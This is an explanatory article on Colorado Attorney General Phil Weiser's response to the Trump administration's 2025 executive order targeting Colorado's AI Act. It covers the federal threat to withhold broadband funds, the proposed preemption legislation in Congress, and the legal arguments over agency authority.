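# Phil Weiser's response to the Trump administration's action against Colorado's AI law

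## Colorado's AI law and the federal order against it

Phil Weiser, a Democrat, is the attorney general of Colorado and will become its governor in early 2027. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state laws on artificial intelligence. The only law he singled out was a Colorado statute that Weiser alone could enforce. Trump told federal agencies to challenge such laws in court and look for ways to withhold federal money from states that kept them. Weiser promised to sue, although he too wanted the Colorado statute revised.

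The dispute continued through an election year. Weiser, who had served in the Clinton and Obama administrations, beat US Senator Michael Bennet in the Democratic primary for governor on June 30, 2026. He was 10 percentage points ahead when the Associated Press called the race, according to Paul (2026), in *Phil Weiser overcomes big spending, name ID to beat Michael Bennet*. The contest was partly about which man would better challenge Trump, according to WPLG's *Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser wins Democratic primary for governor* (2026). A promise to take the administration to court was therefore also useful in the campaign. Weiser won the general election on November 3, the Associated Press reported in *Democrat Phil Weiser wins election for governor in Colorado* (2026).

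### What the Colorado AI Act required

Colorado's legislature passed the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) in May 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it with a letter asking lawmakers to improve it before it took effect. The Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about a person's job, schooling, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It targeted algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. The word "impact" extended the definition to disparate impact, in which a system produces worse results for a protected group even though nobody intended it to. The definition exempted a company that used a system solely to widen its applicant pool for diversity or to redress past discrimination.

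The Act imposed duties on developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them to make decisions about people. Both had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination.

Colorado's AI law would have applied, for example, to a Denver hospital group with 2,000 employees that licensed a tool to rank job applicants. The tool's developer would have had to give the hospital group documents on the tool's intended uses, the kinds of data behind it, its known risks of discrimination and the tests for them. The developer would also have had to post a summary of its high-risk systems online. The hospital group would have had to run a risk-management program, assess the tool's impact every year, and tell applicants beforehand that an AI system would factor into the decision. Applicants rejected on the tool's advice would have had a right to the main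 reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A company that found its system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool recommends 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. Since 1978, federal employment agencies have treated anything under 80 percent as a warning sign. The gap alone would not have violated the Colorado AI Act. Weiser's office would have had to consider whether the difference was unlawful and whether the companies had taken reasonable care to prevent it. In hiring, whether a difference is unlawful depends largely on whether the tool measures something the job needs. A company that had met the Act's paperwork duties began with a presumption in its favor. Only the attorney general could sue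 under the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection law.

The Act never took effect, so Colorado was not enforcing it at any point in the dispute. It was originally due to start on February 1, 2026. Lawmakers failed to agree on a rewrite in the spring of 2025 and again in a special session that August, when they instead postponed the start to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, they replaced the Act with another law that starts on January 1, 2027.

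### The case for one national standard

Trump gave his reasons in the first section of Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that state-by-state regulation "creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their own borders, which burdens interstate commerce.

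The argument for a single national standard has considerable merit. A language model or a hiring tool is the same product in Denver and in Dallas, and a developer that cannot cheaply build a version for each state will tend to build for the strictest one. Voters in the other states then live under a rule they had no part in making. Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small firms, since a firm of ten people needs the same legal reading of a statute as a firm of ten thousand. S&P Global Market Intelligence, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported about 100 AI measures in 38 states in the latest legislative year. It also quoted Kara Lowe, who heads a Kansas City technology association, as saying that chief executives tell her they struggle to innovate without knowing which rules will apply.

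In late 2025, fifty different state regimes were still a forecast. According to S&P, Colorado, California, New York and Texas had passed the most laws aimed directly at AI, so a company faced a few demanding states and scattered, narrower statutes elsewhere. The forecast may have been sound, but the remedy is an act of Congress. Trump conceded this when he wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" and presented the order as a way to check the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until a national standard existed.

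Trump also argued that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. The hospital's tool illustrates this argument. Federal law already forbids an employer to adjust test scores by sex, so a developer worried about the gap between 40 and 28 would more likely remove whatever input was widening it, such as a preference for an unbroken work history. If an unbroken work history does predict who will do the job well, the law will have led the developer to make the tool's rankings less accurate.

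That can happen, and a cautious company might do it even where a court would have found the original gap lawful. But if the input predicts little, or the developer trained the tool on the choices of managers who favored men, removing it doesn't reduce accuracy and may improve it. The order also quotes the Act's phrase "differential treatment or impact" without the word before it, "unlawful". The Act did not ban a gap that the employer could justify under existing discrimination law. The pressure toward worse predictions would have come from uncertainty about which gaps were lawful, which is a real drawback of the Act but a smaller one than a legal command to falsify results.

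Others had criticized Colorado's law on policy grounds without making the charge of falsehood. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the Act first on a list of the ten worst state ideas for AI regulation in 2025.

### What Trump ordered

Section 3 of the order gave the US Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt (displace) it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The Justice Department created the task force in a memo dated January 9, 2026, and later joined a lawsuit against Weiser over the Act.

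Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. The Colorado AI Act could fall into both categories, the first because of how Trump read its discrimination ban and the second because of its duties to report to the state. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, presumed that the Act would be on the list.

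Much of the order depends on that list. The law firm Baker Botts, in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, described a sequence in which Commerce first identifies laws and the task force then takes up referrals, though the order lets the task force sue without waiting. The broadband penalty in section 5 does require the list, because it applies to states with laws "identified pursuant to section 4". Under section 6, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and its 90-day period begins only when Commerce publishes the list.

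In Section 7, Trump gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, until March 11 to explain when federal law on deception preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it distorts a model's answers to comply with state law.

Section 8 required two White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most matters of data centers and computing infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the order does not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from listing one.

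An earlier version of the order had leaked on November 19, 2025. It named California along with Colorado and objected to California's new disclosure law for developers of the most powerful models. It also lacked the exceptions in section 8 of the final order. Trump's final text dropped the reference to California, leaving Colorado as the only state named. Judging by the draft language that longform.social reproduced, the funding threat barely changed. Both versions make listed states ineligible for certain broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

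Between the order's leak and its signing, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws failed to get one into the annual defense bill, as the law firm Cooley noted in *Showdown* (2025). The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for some years. It required an act of Congress, while the administration could issue the order without a vote.

### Broadband money and other grants

The largest identifiable sum at stake is in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs. Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion, according to NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025). Each state first pays companies to connect homes and businesses that lack good service. The money left after those awards is the state's non-deployment money, as POTs and PANs explained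 in *Status of BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025), and states had planned to spend it on other purposes.

The remainder is unusually large, about $21 billion nationally. NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, credits the administration's switch from preferring fiber-optic cable to choosing the cheapest technology, Roll Call reported in *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Section 5 of the order would make states with listed AI laws ineligible for that remainder without affecting their construction awards.

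The threat to withhold these funds had a weakness from the start, because the states did not yet have the money. In June 2025, six months before the order, NTIA had withdrawn its approval for every non-deployment activity and stopped reimbursing new costs. Even states with no AI law could not spend the funds that a state defying Trump risked losing. The threat would gain force only once NTIA released the money to some states and refused it to others.

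The rest of section 5 is broader and vaguer. It requires every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, which the agency has some freedom to award or refuse, and decide whether it may attach conditions about AI laws. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary money. The plan also cautioned against interfering with "prudent" state laws, as the law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, but the order contains no such caution.

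The order lets a state with an existing conflicting law keep a discretionary grant if it signs a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant period. Such an agreement would have effectively suspended the Colorado AI Act for that period, because only the attorney general could enforce it. The broadband clause contains no comparable option, so a listed state would presumably have to repeal or amend its law to get the money back. Whether agencies may attach any of these conditions without Congress is a separate legal dispute.

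### The missing list

Commerce missed its March 11, 2026 deadline to publish the list, though some online trackers of AI law give that date as the publication date. On April 24, Axios reported in *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) that the Commerce evaluation, the broadband conditions and the FTC statement had not appeared. The proposal to Congress had come out in March as four pages of priorities.

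Commerce had not officially placed Colorado on any list by late April, although two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, had urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on February 19 to include their own states' AI laws. In their letter, which Evans's office posted, they warned of ceding AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party. It is uncertain whether Commerce published an evaluation after April. If it did so after mid-May, it could not have listed the Colorado AI Act, which no longer existed by then.

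In July, the FTC proposed a statement with a warning for companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, Law360 reported in *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Colorado had already repealed its AI law by then, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

On March 6 Roth postponed the guidance on non-deployment broadband money, including which states would be ineligible. She did so to review comments and hear again from state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June she promised a House subcommittee that the guidance would come "this summer", Roll Call reported in *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On September 3 NTIA issued a notice about another round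 of construction, for unserved addresses that the first round had missed. NTIA left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", and Roll Call's account mentions no condition about AI laws.

NTIA will not issue that guidance until it knows what the extra round costs, a spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast (*More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). The notice allows up to 97 days to settle the list of addresses, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal review, so the round could run into June 2027. It will also reduce the amount Trump can threaten to withhold. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round would cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, leaving roughly $12 billion to $15 billion of the $21 billion. On September 30 senators were still pressing NTIA for an answer, Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*,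 and the non-deployment money remained on hold for every state, regardless of its AI laws.

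## What Weiser said and what he wants from Congress

Weiser threatened to sue 16 days before Trump signed the order. He made the threat in a November 25, 2025, letter to the party leaders of the House and Senate, as Colorado Politics reported in *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*. Republicans in Congress were then trying again to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, probably as part of the annual defense bill, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The White House's draft order had leaked the week before, but Reuters was reporting that it was on hold, the news site PYMNTS noted. Most of Weiser's letter, which his office posted as *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, is about the moratorium, and one paragraph contains the threat to sue.

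On the same day, 36 state attorneys general sent Congress a joint letter opposing the moratorium, according to their national association, NAAG (2025). Weiser wrote separately to add views from his experience in Colorado, including the terms under which he would accept federal preemption of state law.

### The letter to Congress

Weiser asked Congress to write a substantive AI law soon, with enforceable limits that vary with the risk in each sector. He had recently met parents whose children died by suicide or overdose after using social media and AI chatbots.

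Weiser wrote that such a law could properly preempt state regulation if it were "robust and protective" and state attorneys general could enforce it. He added that the best framework would preempt state regulation "in most areas". This is a large concession from a state's chief legal officer, though state enforcement would preserve the power of offices like his own. A better reason for requiring it is that a national standard only a federal agency can enforce goes unenforced whenever an administration loses interest in it.

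A moratorium would be different because it would remove state rules without replacing them. Weiser thought it might also give companies immunity for harm they caused with AI. He pointed to Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress wrote it for the early internet, and Meta was now invoking it against states that had sued over harm to children's mental health.

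Weiser wrote in his letter about the draft order that federal attempts to force a change of policy through "intimidation and the illegal withholding of funds are unlawful and unconstitutional", but he cited no statute or precedent for this claim. If Trump adopted the draft, he wrote, "we will again turn to the courts to defend the rule of law". Weiser has sued the administration so often that his office keeps a public tracker of the cases. Trump kept the funding threat in the order he signed, which met Weiser's condition for suing.

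Weiser kept to this position after the signing. The following week, Axios reported in *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* that he was threatening to sue and wanted to fix the Colorado AI Act rather than repeal it. In a statement to Axios, he called it a mistake to block states from acting against practices "that harm consumers". Axios described the threatened suit as a defense of state law, but in the letter Weiser had threatened to sue over the withholding of money, and he could win that case without arguing for the Act.

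### What he thought was wrong with Colorado's law

Weiser told Congress that Colorado's AI Act had "much room for improvement" and that he had asked the state legislature to revise it. He also repeated a warning that state action on AI "risks creating a patchwork quilt of obligations" and unnecessary costs. As an example, he cited the cost that Colorado's law imposed on those who use AI "in certain contexts like hiring".

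The warning came from his September 30 speech, *Towards Effective AI Governance* (2025). He argued that the Act burdened businesses that use AI, including small ones whose software poses little risk, when it should have emphasized testing and transparency by developers. He also said it failed to separate high-risk from low-risk uses. In the case of the Denver hospital group, Weiser would presumably have shifted work from the hospital to the company that built the ranking tool. The Act already required documents and a public summary from that company, so he was objecting to how it divided duties between the two. He also wanted to exempt start-ups, such as companies no more than five years old with at most $10 million in capital raised and $5 million in revenue.

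Weiser's broader objection was that lawmakers should regulate harmful outcomes rather than the technology used. He cited Citigroup, which federal regulators penalized for discriminating against Armenian American credit applicants based on their surnames. Citigroup had not used AI to do this, so a law limited to AI would not have covered the case. The example supports his argument, but it fits awkwardly with his wish to put the main burden on developers, because a ban on discriminatory lending falls mostly on the lender, whatever tool it uses.

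His model for a federal law also looks more like the Colorado AI Act than his criticism suggests. In June 2023 he led 22 other attorneys general in advising NTIA, the agency that now controls the broadband money, as his office announced in *Attorney General Phil Weiser urges federal agency to prioritize transparent, risk-based approach* (2023). He said in the September speech that the coalition wanted legislation to focus on high-risk uses in areas such as lending, housing, education and employment. Companies would disclose which decisions relied on AI, what data informed them and how people could challenge them. The coalition also favored impact assessments and outside audits for high-risk systems. Most of these measures were in the Colorado AI Act. Weiser seems to have objected less to the act's aims than to how many businesses it covered and how much it required of small ones.

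Weiser publicly called for changes to the Act in September 2024, four months after it passed, so his criticism was not a reaction to Trump. In May 2025 he told a state senate committee that a proposed rewrite was "inadequate to address the unintended and problematic consequences" of the Act and recommended a delay if lawmakers could do no better (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). That August he warned a broadband conference that the law could stifle innovation and drive businesses elsewhere, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). In the September speech he said his department would not start writing rules under the Act until the 2026 legislative session ended, because lawmakers might soon make them obsolete.

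The replacement law of May 2026 moved the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which is roughly what Weiser had asked for. By October his department was writing rules for the new law, and three consumer and privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), were pressing the department to strengthen the rules.

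### A preference that dates from 2019

Weiser's readiness to yield to Congress comes from his work on data privacy. In April 2019, three months into his first term, he described state privacy laws as what economists call a second-best solution (*Data is King*). The "first best solution" was a comprehensive federal law that state attorneys general could enforce, as they can the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. He said differing state laws made compliance hard for companies. That August, he added that having no privacy protections would be worse than leaving them to the states.

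Weiser therefore ranked a good federal law first, state laws second and no law last. He could ask Congress for preemption and still oppose a moratorium in the same letter because a moratorium on its own would have left Colorado with no law.

In his letter, Weiser cited the 2019 speech to show that he had already accepted preemption for privacy, which is a generous reading of the speech. He had preferred a federal law and complained about inconsistent state laws, but he had not said that Congress should override them. A federal privacy law could set a minimum and let states go further. His position on AI goes beyond the one he took on privacy in 2019.

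The ranking also has a practical weakness, because Congress may not act. Weiser said in 2019 that partisan politics might make a federal privacy law impossible, and in *Making Progress on Data Privacy* (2024) he was still describing a second-best world. If AI legislation follows the same course, state laws will be the only ones for a long time, and the patchwork he warned about will grow.

### Weiser and Polis on the moratorium

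Weiser had already opposed a moratorium in May 2025, when a House committee added a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill. According to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs* (2025), he and the attorneys general of Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont led a letter opposing the ban, signed by 40 attorneys general, including those of Arkansas, Louisiana and Utah. Weiser said that Congress's failure to lead on AI was "forcing states to act" and that a 10-year ban would be "a huge mistake".

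By September, Weiser suggested that the ban might have been meant to make states legislate against general harms, such as unfair denial of credit, rather than against AI in particular, which was his own advice to states. But he thought ten years was far too long, and he feared companies would use the wording to claim exemption even from laws that apply to everyone. In the November letter he again objected to a moratorium that was lengthy and unlimited in scope, which does not rule out his accepting a short and narrow one.

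Governor Polis, also a Democrat, was closer to the administration's position than Weiser was. He initially supported a federal moratorium, Axios reported, and still backed a national framework after Trump signed the order. When he signed the Act in 2024, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could deter competition. In December 2025 he told Colorado Politics that he was "very frustrated" with Congress and that the patchwork would grow the longer Congress "dithers."

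Weiser and Polis wanted much the same federal law, but Polis had been willing to suspend state rules before Congress wrote it. They also responded differently to the funding threat. Polis looked to a working group for a new state bill, partly to avoid losing the broadband money, according to Colorado Politics. This was prudent for a governor with a budget to protect, but it also illustrates the pressure Weiser was complaining about, since the risk of losing the money gave Colorado a reason to change its law before any funds had been withheld.

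### Whether his criticism helps Trump

In his September speech, Weiser agreed with Trump that differing state laws raise costs, that they burden young companies most, and that the country needs one standard. He also said Colorado's law was creating barriers to investment. A reader could fairly ask what he was defending. His statements support Trump's case on the policy question, and an administration lawyer could quote them. Complaints about the Act are also harder to dismiss as industry lobbying because the only official who could enforce it shares them.

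Weiser's criticism of the Act gives Trump much less help on the law. A state may pass a costly or clumsy statute without violating the Constitution, and the statute's faults do not give a president power over money that Congress appropriated. Weiser also did not endorse Trump's claim that the Act might force models to produce false results. He complained about the Act's cost and coverage, and he treated bias in automated decisions as a real problem.

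Trump and Weiser also disagree about what a national standard should do. Trump's order calls for a "minimally burdensome" standard, while Weiser would give up state law only for one that protects consumers and that states can enforce.

Weiser answered the objection in his letter, writing that where states adopt problematic laws, "the answer is to improve them, not to block ..." from protecting consumers. By then, Colorado's lawmakers had twice failed to improve their own law. They succeeded in May 2026, which supports his argument, although they acted under federal pressure and might have taken longer without it. His answer is weaker against the problem of a patchwork of state laws, because even fifty well-written laws can conflict. A company gains little from Colorado's improvements if Illinois improves its own law in a conflicting way. Weiser urged states to make their laws compatible,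 but his full solution was an act of Congress.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Members introduced more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress and passed none, Colorado Politics reported, citing the Brennan Center for Justice. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium in the budget bill. Trump endorsed the second attempt, through the defense bill, according to a letter that Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent to colleagues (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). That attempt failed in December 2025.

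The next serious proposal was a bipartisan draft released on June 4, 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It differed from the earlier moratoriums in two ways that mattered to Weiser's argument. It offered some federal rules in exchange, requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It also barred only state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most deployers fell outside its direct scope, PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted. It would not have replaced a law like Colorado's, which sets duties for employers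 and lenders toward the people they assess.

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases, and on July 23 they introduced the revised bill as the FRONTIER Act, with three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors. The bill, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objected that the preemption no longer had a time limit and would permanently restrict states (ARI).

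The FRONTIER Act would give Weiser part of what he wants by putting the burden on the largest developers and sparing start-ups, as he had recommended. But its national standard concerns catastrophic risk, whereas his letter was about chatbots that harm children and his speech was largely about credit, housing and jobs. His condition for accepting preemption was an enforcement role for state attorneys general, and the sponsors' summary in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists no such role. Even if the bill passed, Colorado would probably still need its own law on automated decisions.

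Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state AI laws will outlast the change in control, but says the change could bring a federal standard. By that January, Weiser will be leaving to become governor, and any power that Congress gives to state attorneys general will go to his successor.

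## Whether federal agencies can override or defund state AI laws

Without a preemption law from Congress, the administration has had to rely on federal agencies' existing powers. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), a case about telephone regulation, the Supreme Court held that an agency can displace state law only when it acts within authority that Congress gave it. A president cannot add to that authority by executive order. Trump's order therefore preempts no state law by itself, as Bullock explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI.

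Weiser called the funding threat unconstitutional without saying why, so the detailed arguments against it come from others. He led the states' reply to the FCC and signed a Massachusetts-led reply to the FTC.

### Conditions on federal grants

Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, even to get them to do things it could not order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But the Court requires conditions to be clear enough that states know what they are accepting, and to relate to the purpose of the federal program. States must also have a real choice to refuse the money. In 2012, the Court found for the first time that Congress had broken this last rule, by threatening to take away states' existing Medicaid money, more than 10 percent of an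 average state's budget, unless they expanded the program.

Before a court considers any of this, it has to decide whether Congress allowed the agency to add conditions to the funding. The Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so an agency that adds a condition without permission from Congress is changing the terms on which Congress granted the money.

Colorado and other states won a case partly on this ground in 2025. Trump had ordered agencies to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The Department of Transportation then added a condition to all its grant agreements requiring recipients to help enforce immigration law. The states sued and obtained a preliminary injunction, which blocked the condition while the case went on. In November 2025, according to Bullock, a federal district court in Rhode Island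 ruled that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions.

The plan for AI laws similarly relies on a presidential order to add a condition, which Congress never wrote, to a grant program about something else. But the ruling came from a single trial court, and Bullock cautioned that a higher court might not uphold it. Congress also made decisions about the broadband program unusually hard to challenge.

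### The administration's reading of the broadband law

Trump tried to connect AI laws to broadband in the order, writing that a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatened to undermine both construction under BEAD, the broadband program, and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) summarized an account by Brian McGrail, who advised the deputy secretary of commerce in the Biden administration, of the legal theory this seems to imply. The administration had not yet fully argued that theory in court. Under this theory, state laws that hold back AI reduce demand for the networks BEAD pays for, because AI applications rely on fast connections. NTIA, which must approve each state's plan, could then use the statute's broad approval language to protect that demand.

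McGrail replied that the statute is about "deploying service and connecting locations" and never mentions AI. He argued that the administration's reading would let NTIA control whatever people do over a federally funded network. He also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides an issue of vast economic and political importance.

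The administration's theory makes some economic sense, since people do buy faster connections to use new services, but it has no obvious limit as a reading of the statute. Under it, NTIA could also punish states for their laws on online gambling, telehealth and streaming, which all affect how much people use the internet. The link to broadband is especially weak for the Colorado AI Act. Requiring a Denver hospital group to tell job applicants that software will rank them does not harm a company laying cable to ranches on the plains. Bullock called the connection "a hard argument to take seriously".

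A weak link would not necessarily have invalidated the condition if Congress had written it. The Court accepted a fairly loose connection in *Dole*, between the drinking age and safe highways. But Congress considered a milder version in June 2025 and dropped it. The final drafts of the moratorium in the budget bill would have put broadband money at risk only in states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new funding, Bullock noted, whereas Trump's order threatens money that Congress had already provided for every state. The moratorium's failure makes it harder to believe that the 2021 statute already gave NTIA this power, though it doesn't settle what the statute means.

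The states' claim of coercion looks weaker, although Bullock thought it at least arguable. Colorado's entire BEAD allocation was about $827 million over several years, and the state spends roughly $44 billion a year. Only part of the allocation is at risk, so the potential loss is much closer to the highway money in *Dole* than to Medicaid. The clear-notice rule helps the states more, because NTIA allocated the money in June 2023, when nobody had told them it depended on their AI laws.

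A state might lose even with the better argument, because Congress limited courts' power to review NTIA's decisions on BEAD. It exempted those decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts usually strike down arbitrary agency action. In suits under the BEAD statute, courts must also uphold NTIA's decisions unless they resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that a claim that NTIA exceeded its authority does not arise "under" the statute, so this limit doesn't apply. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but Bullock described the exception as narrow. He gave the states "at least a decent chance" of winning and wrote that nobody knew for sure.

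He also pointed out that having to wait years for the money could deter states even if they would win in court. The pressure is greatest on small, rural states with tight budgets, many of which vote Republican, while California and New York can more easily do without the money.

The order's threat to other discretionary grants is harder to assess. Bullock wrote that the federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Congress gave agencies so much freedom over some of these grants that they may be able to refuse a state for almost any reason. For most of the others, states could make the same objections that succeeded against the Department of Transportation, and they would not face the special obstacles in the broadband law.

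### The suit Weiser threatened

Weiser does not seem to have filed the suit he promised. No news report of one had appeared by December 6, 2026, almost a year after Trump signed the order. His office has often sued the administration, though. It had filed or joined 80 lawsuits since January 2025, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*, a public tracker last updated on September 8. The office counted 45 of them as successful so far, 8 as unsuccessful, and 27 as pending. The tracker's introduction does not mention AI among the subjects of the suits, but it does list federal funding and consumer protection, and a suit over the order could fall under either.

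More likely, Weiser had little to sue over. Federal courts require a plaintiff to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen. Commerce had not listed Colorado by late April 2026, and NTIA was withholding the money from every state.

Courts sometimes let states sue over a funding threat before any money is withheld. In 2017, San Francisco and Santa Clara County challenged Trump's first order against sanctuary jurisdictions before the administration had withheld any grants under it. A federal judge in California found the threat credible enough to hear the case, and an appeals court agreed the following year. In *Trump v. New York* (2020), however, the Supreme Court refused to decide whether Trump could exclude undocumented immigrants from the census count used to divide House seats. The states feared losing seats and federal money, but the Court found that both losses depended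 on too many things that had not happened yet.

Weiser's best opportunity to sue early was probably in the first months after the order, when Colorado was the only state Trump had named and still had the law he objected to. Even then, Trump had told Commerce to withhold broadband money only as far as federal law allowed, and a judge could reasonably have waited to see how Commerce interpreted that limit. The case for suing early became much weaker after Commerce missed its deadline and Colorado repealed the Act. It would become stronger again if Commerce listed the replacement law.

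Weiser did sue when the administration acted against Colorado for other reasons. In *Colorado v. Trump*, he alleges that the White House organized a campaign to punish the state for how it runs its elections and criminal justice system. *State lawsuit alleges White House orchestrated campaign against Colorado* (Bordelon, 2026) reports that his office obtained a White House email asking agencies to identify "immediate actions" they could take "with respect to Colorado". The administration has asked a federal appeals court to shield the Executive Office of the President from further requests for documents and testimony. In *Taking a Stand*, Weiser (2026) wrote on December 4 that the suit had helped protect food assistance and keep a climate research center in the state. He quoted his office's brief, which describes hundreds of millions of dollars in funding that the administration had ended,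 denied or threatened, but he did not mention the AI law among the reasons for the cuts.

### The FCC and telecommunications law

Before Trump signed his order, the FCC was already considering whether to preempt state AI laws. On September 30, 2025, it opened an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks and asked whether state limits on AI might effectively prohibit telecommunications service. The inquiry is separate from the disclosure standard in the order.

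Weiser led 22 states and the District of Columbia in a reply to the FCC on December 17, according to Broadband Breakfast. The coalition included Tennessee and Utah, which have Republican attorneys general. In Arizona, California and other states' *Reply Comments* (2025), the coalition urged the FCC to "stand down" and let Congress decide first. Weiser took the same position in his letter to Congress.

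The FCC relied on section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars states from prohibiting any company, directly or in effect, from providing a telecommunications service. The Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing without changing it, as in a phone call. The states argued that AI is an "information service" because it generates or transforms information, and that the FCC has no authority over such services. They cited *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), in which a federal appeals court held that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it has no power to regulate. The FCC had classified broadband as an information service, which gave up most of its control over providers, and then tried to stop states from passing their own net neutrality rules.

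The hospital group's ranking tool is clearly not telecommunications under this test, since it takes in résumés and returns a ranked list. That does not fully answer the FCC's question, because section 253 can also apply to state rules about other things, such as zoning for cell towers or fees for digging up streets, if they keep a company from offering service. INCOMPAS, a trade group, and the US Chamber of Commerce told the FCC that communications companies use AI to route calls, detect fraud and manage networks. A state that banned AI from call routing might well violate section 253.

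The coalition's better answer was that the FCC had not identified any state law with such an effect. To have that effect under the FCC's own precedent, a state rule must "materially inhibit" a company's ability to compete, and one federal appeals court has required an actual or effective prohibition, not just a possible one. The Colorado AI Act would have covered a phone company that used AI to choose its employees, but it would not have stopped the company from carrying calls.

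The states also argued that Congress must be "unmistakably clear" before an agency upsets the usual balance between federal and state power, a rule the Supreme Court stated in *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991). Congress wrote section 253 in 1996 to open local phone markets to competition. If that section covered every use of AI, the FCC could override state law in medicine, banking and driving.

The coalition's last argument relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. The coalition said that under the FCC's theory, the agency might forbid a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of citations invented by AI. The example is effective, but it concerns how a state runs its own courts, not rules for private employers and lenders. Congress can preempt many such rules under its power over interstate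 commerce, as Weiser wanted it to. For laws like Colorado's, the amendment mainly gives courts a reason to read the federal statute narrowly.

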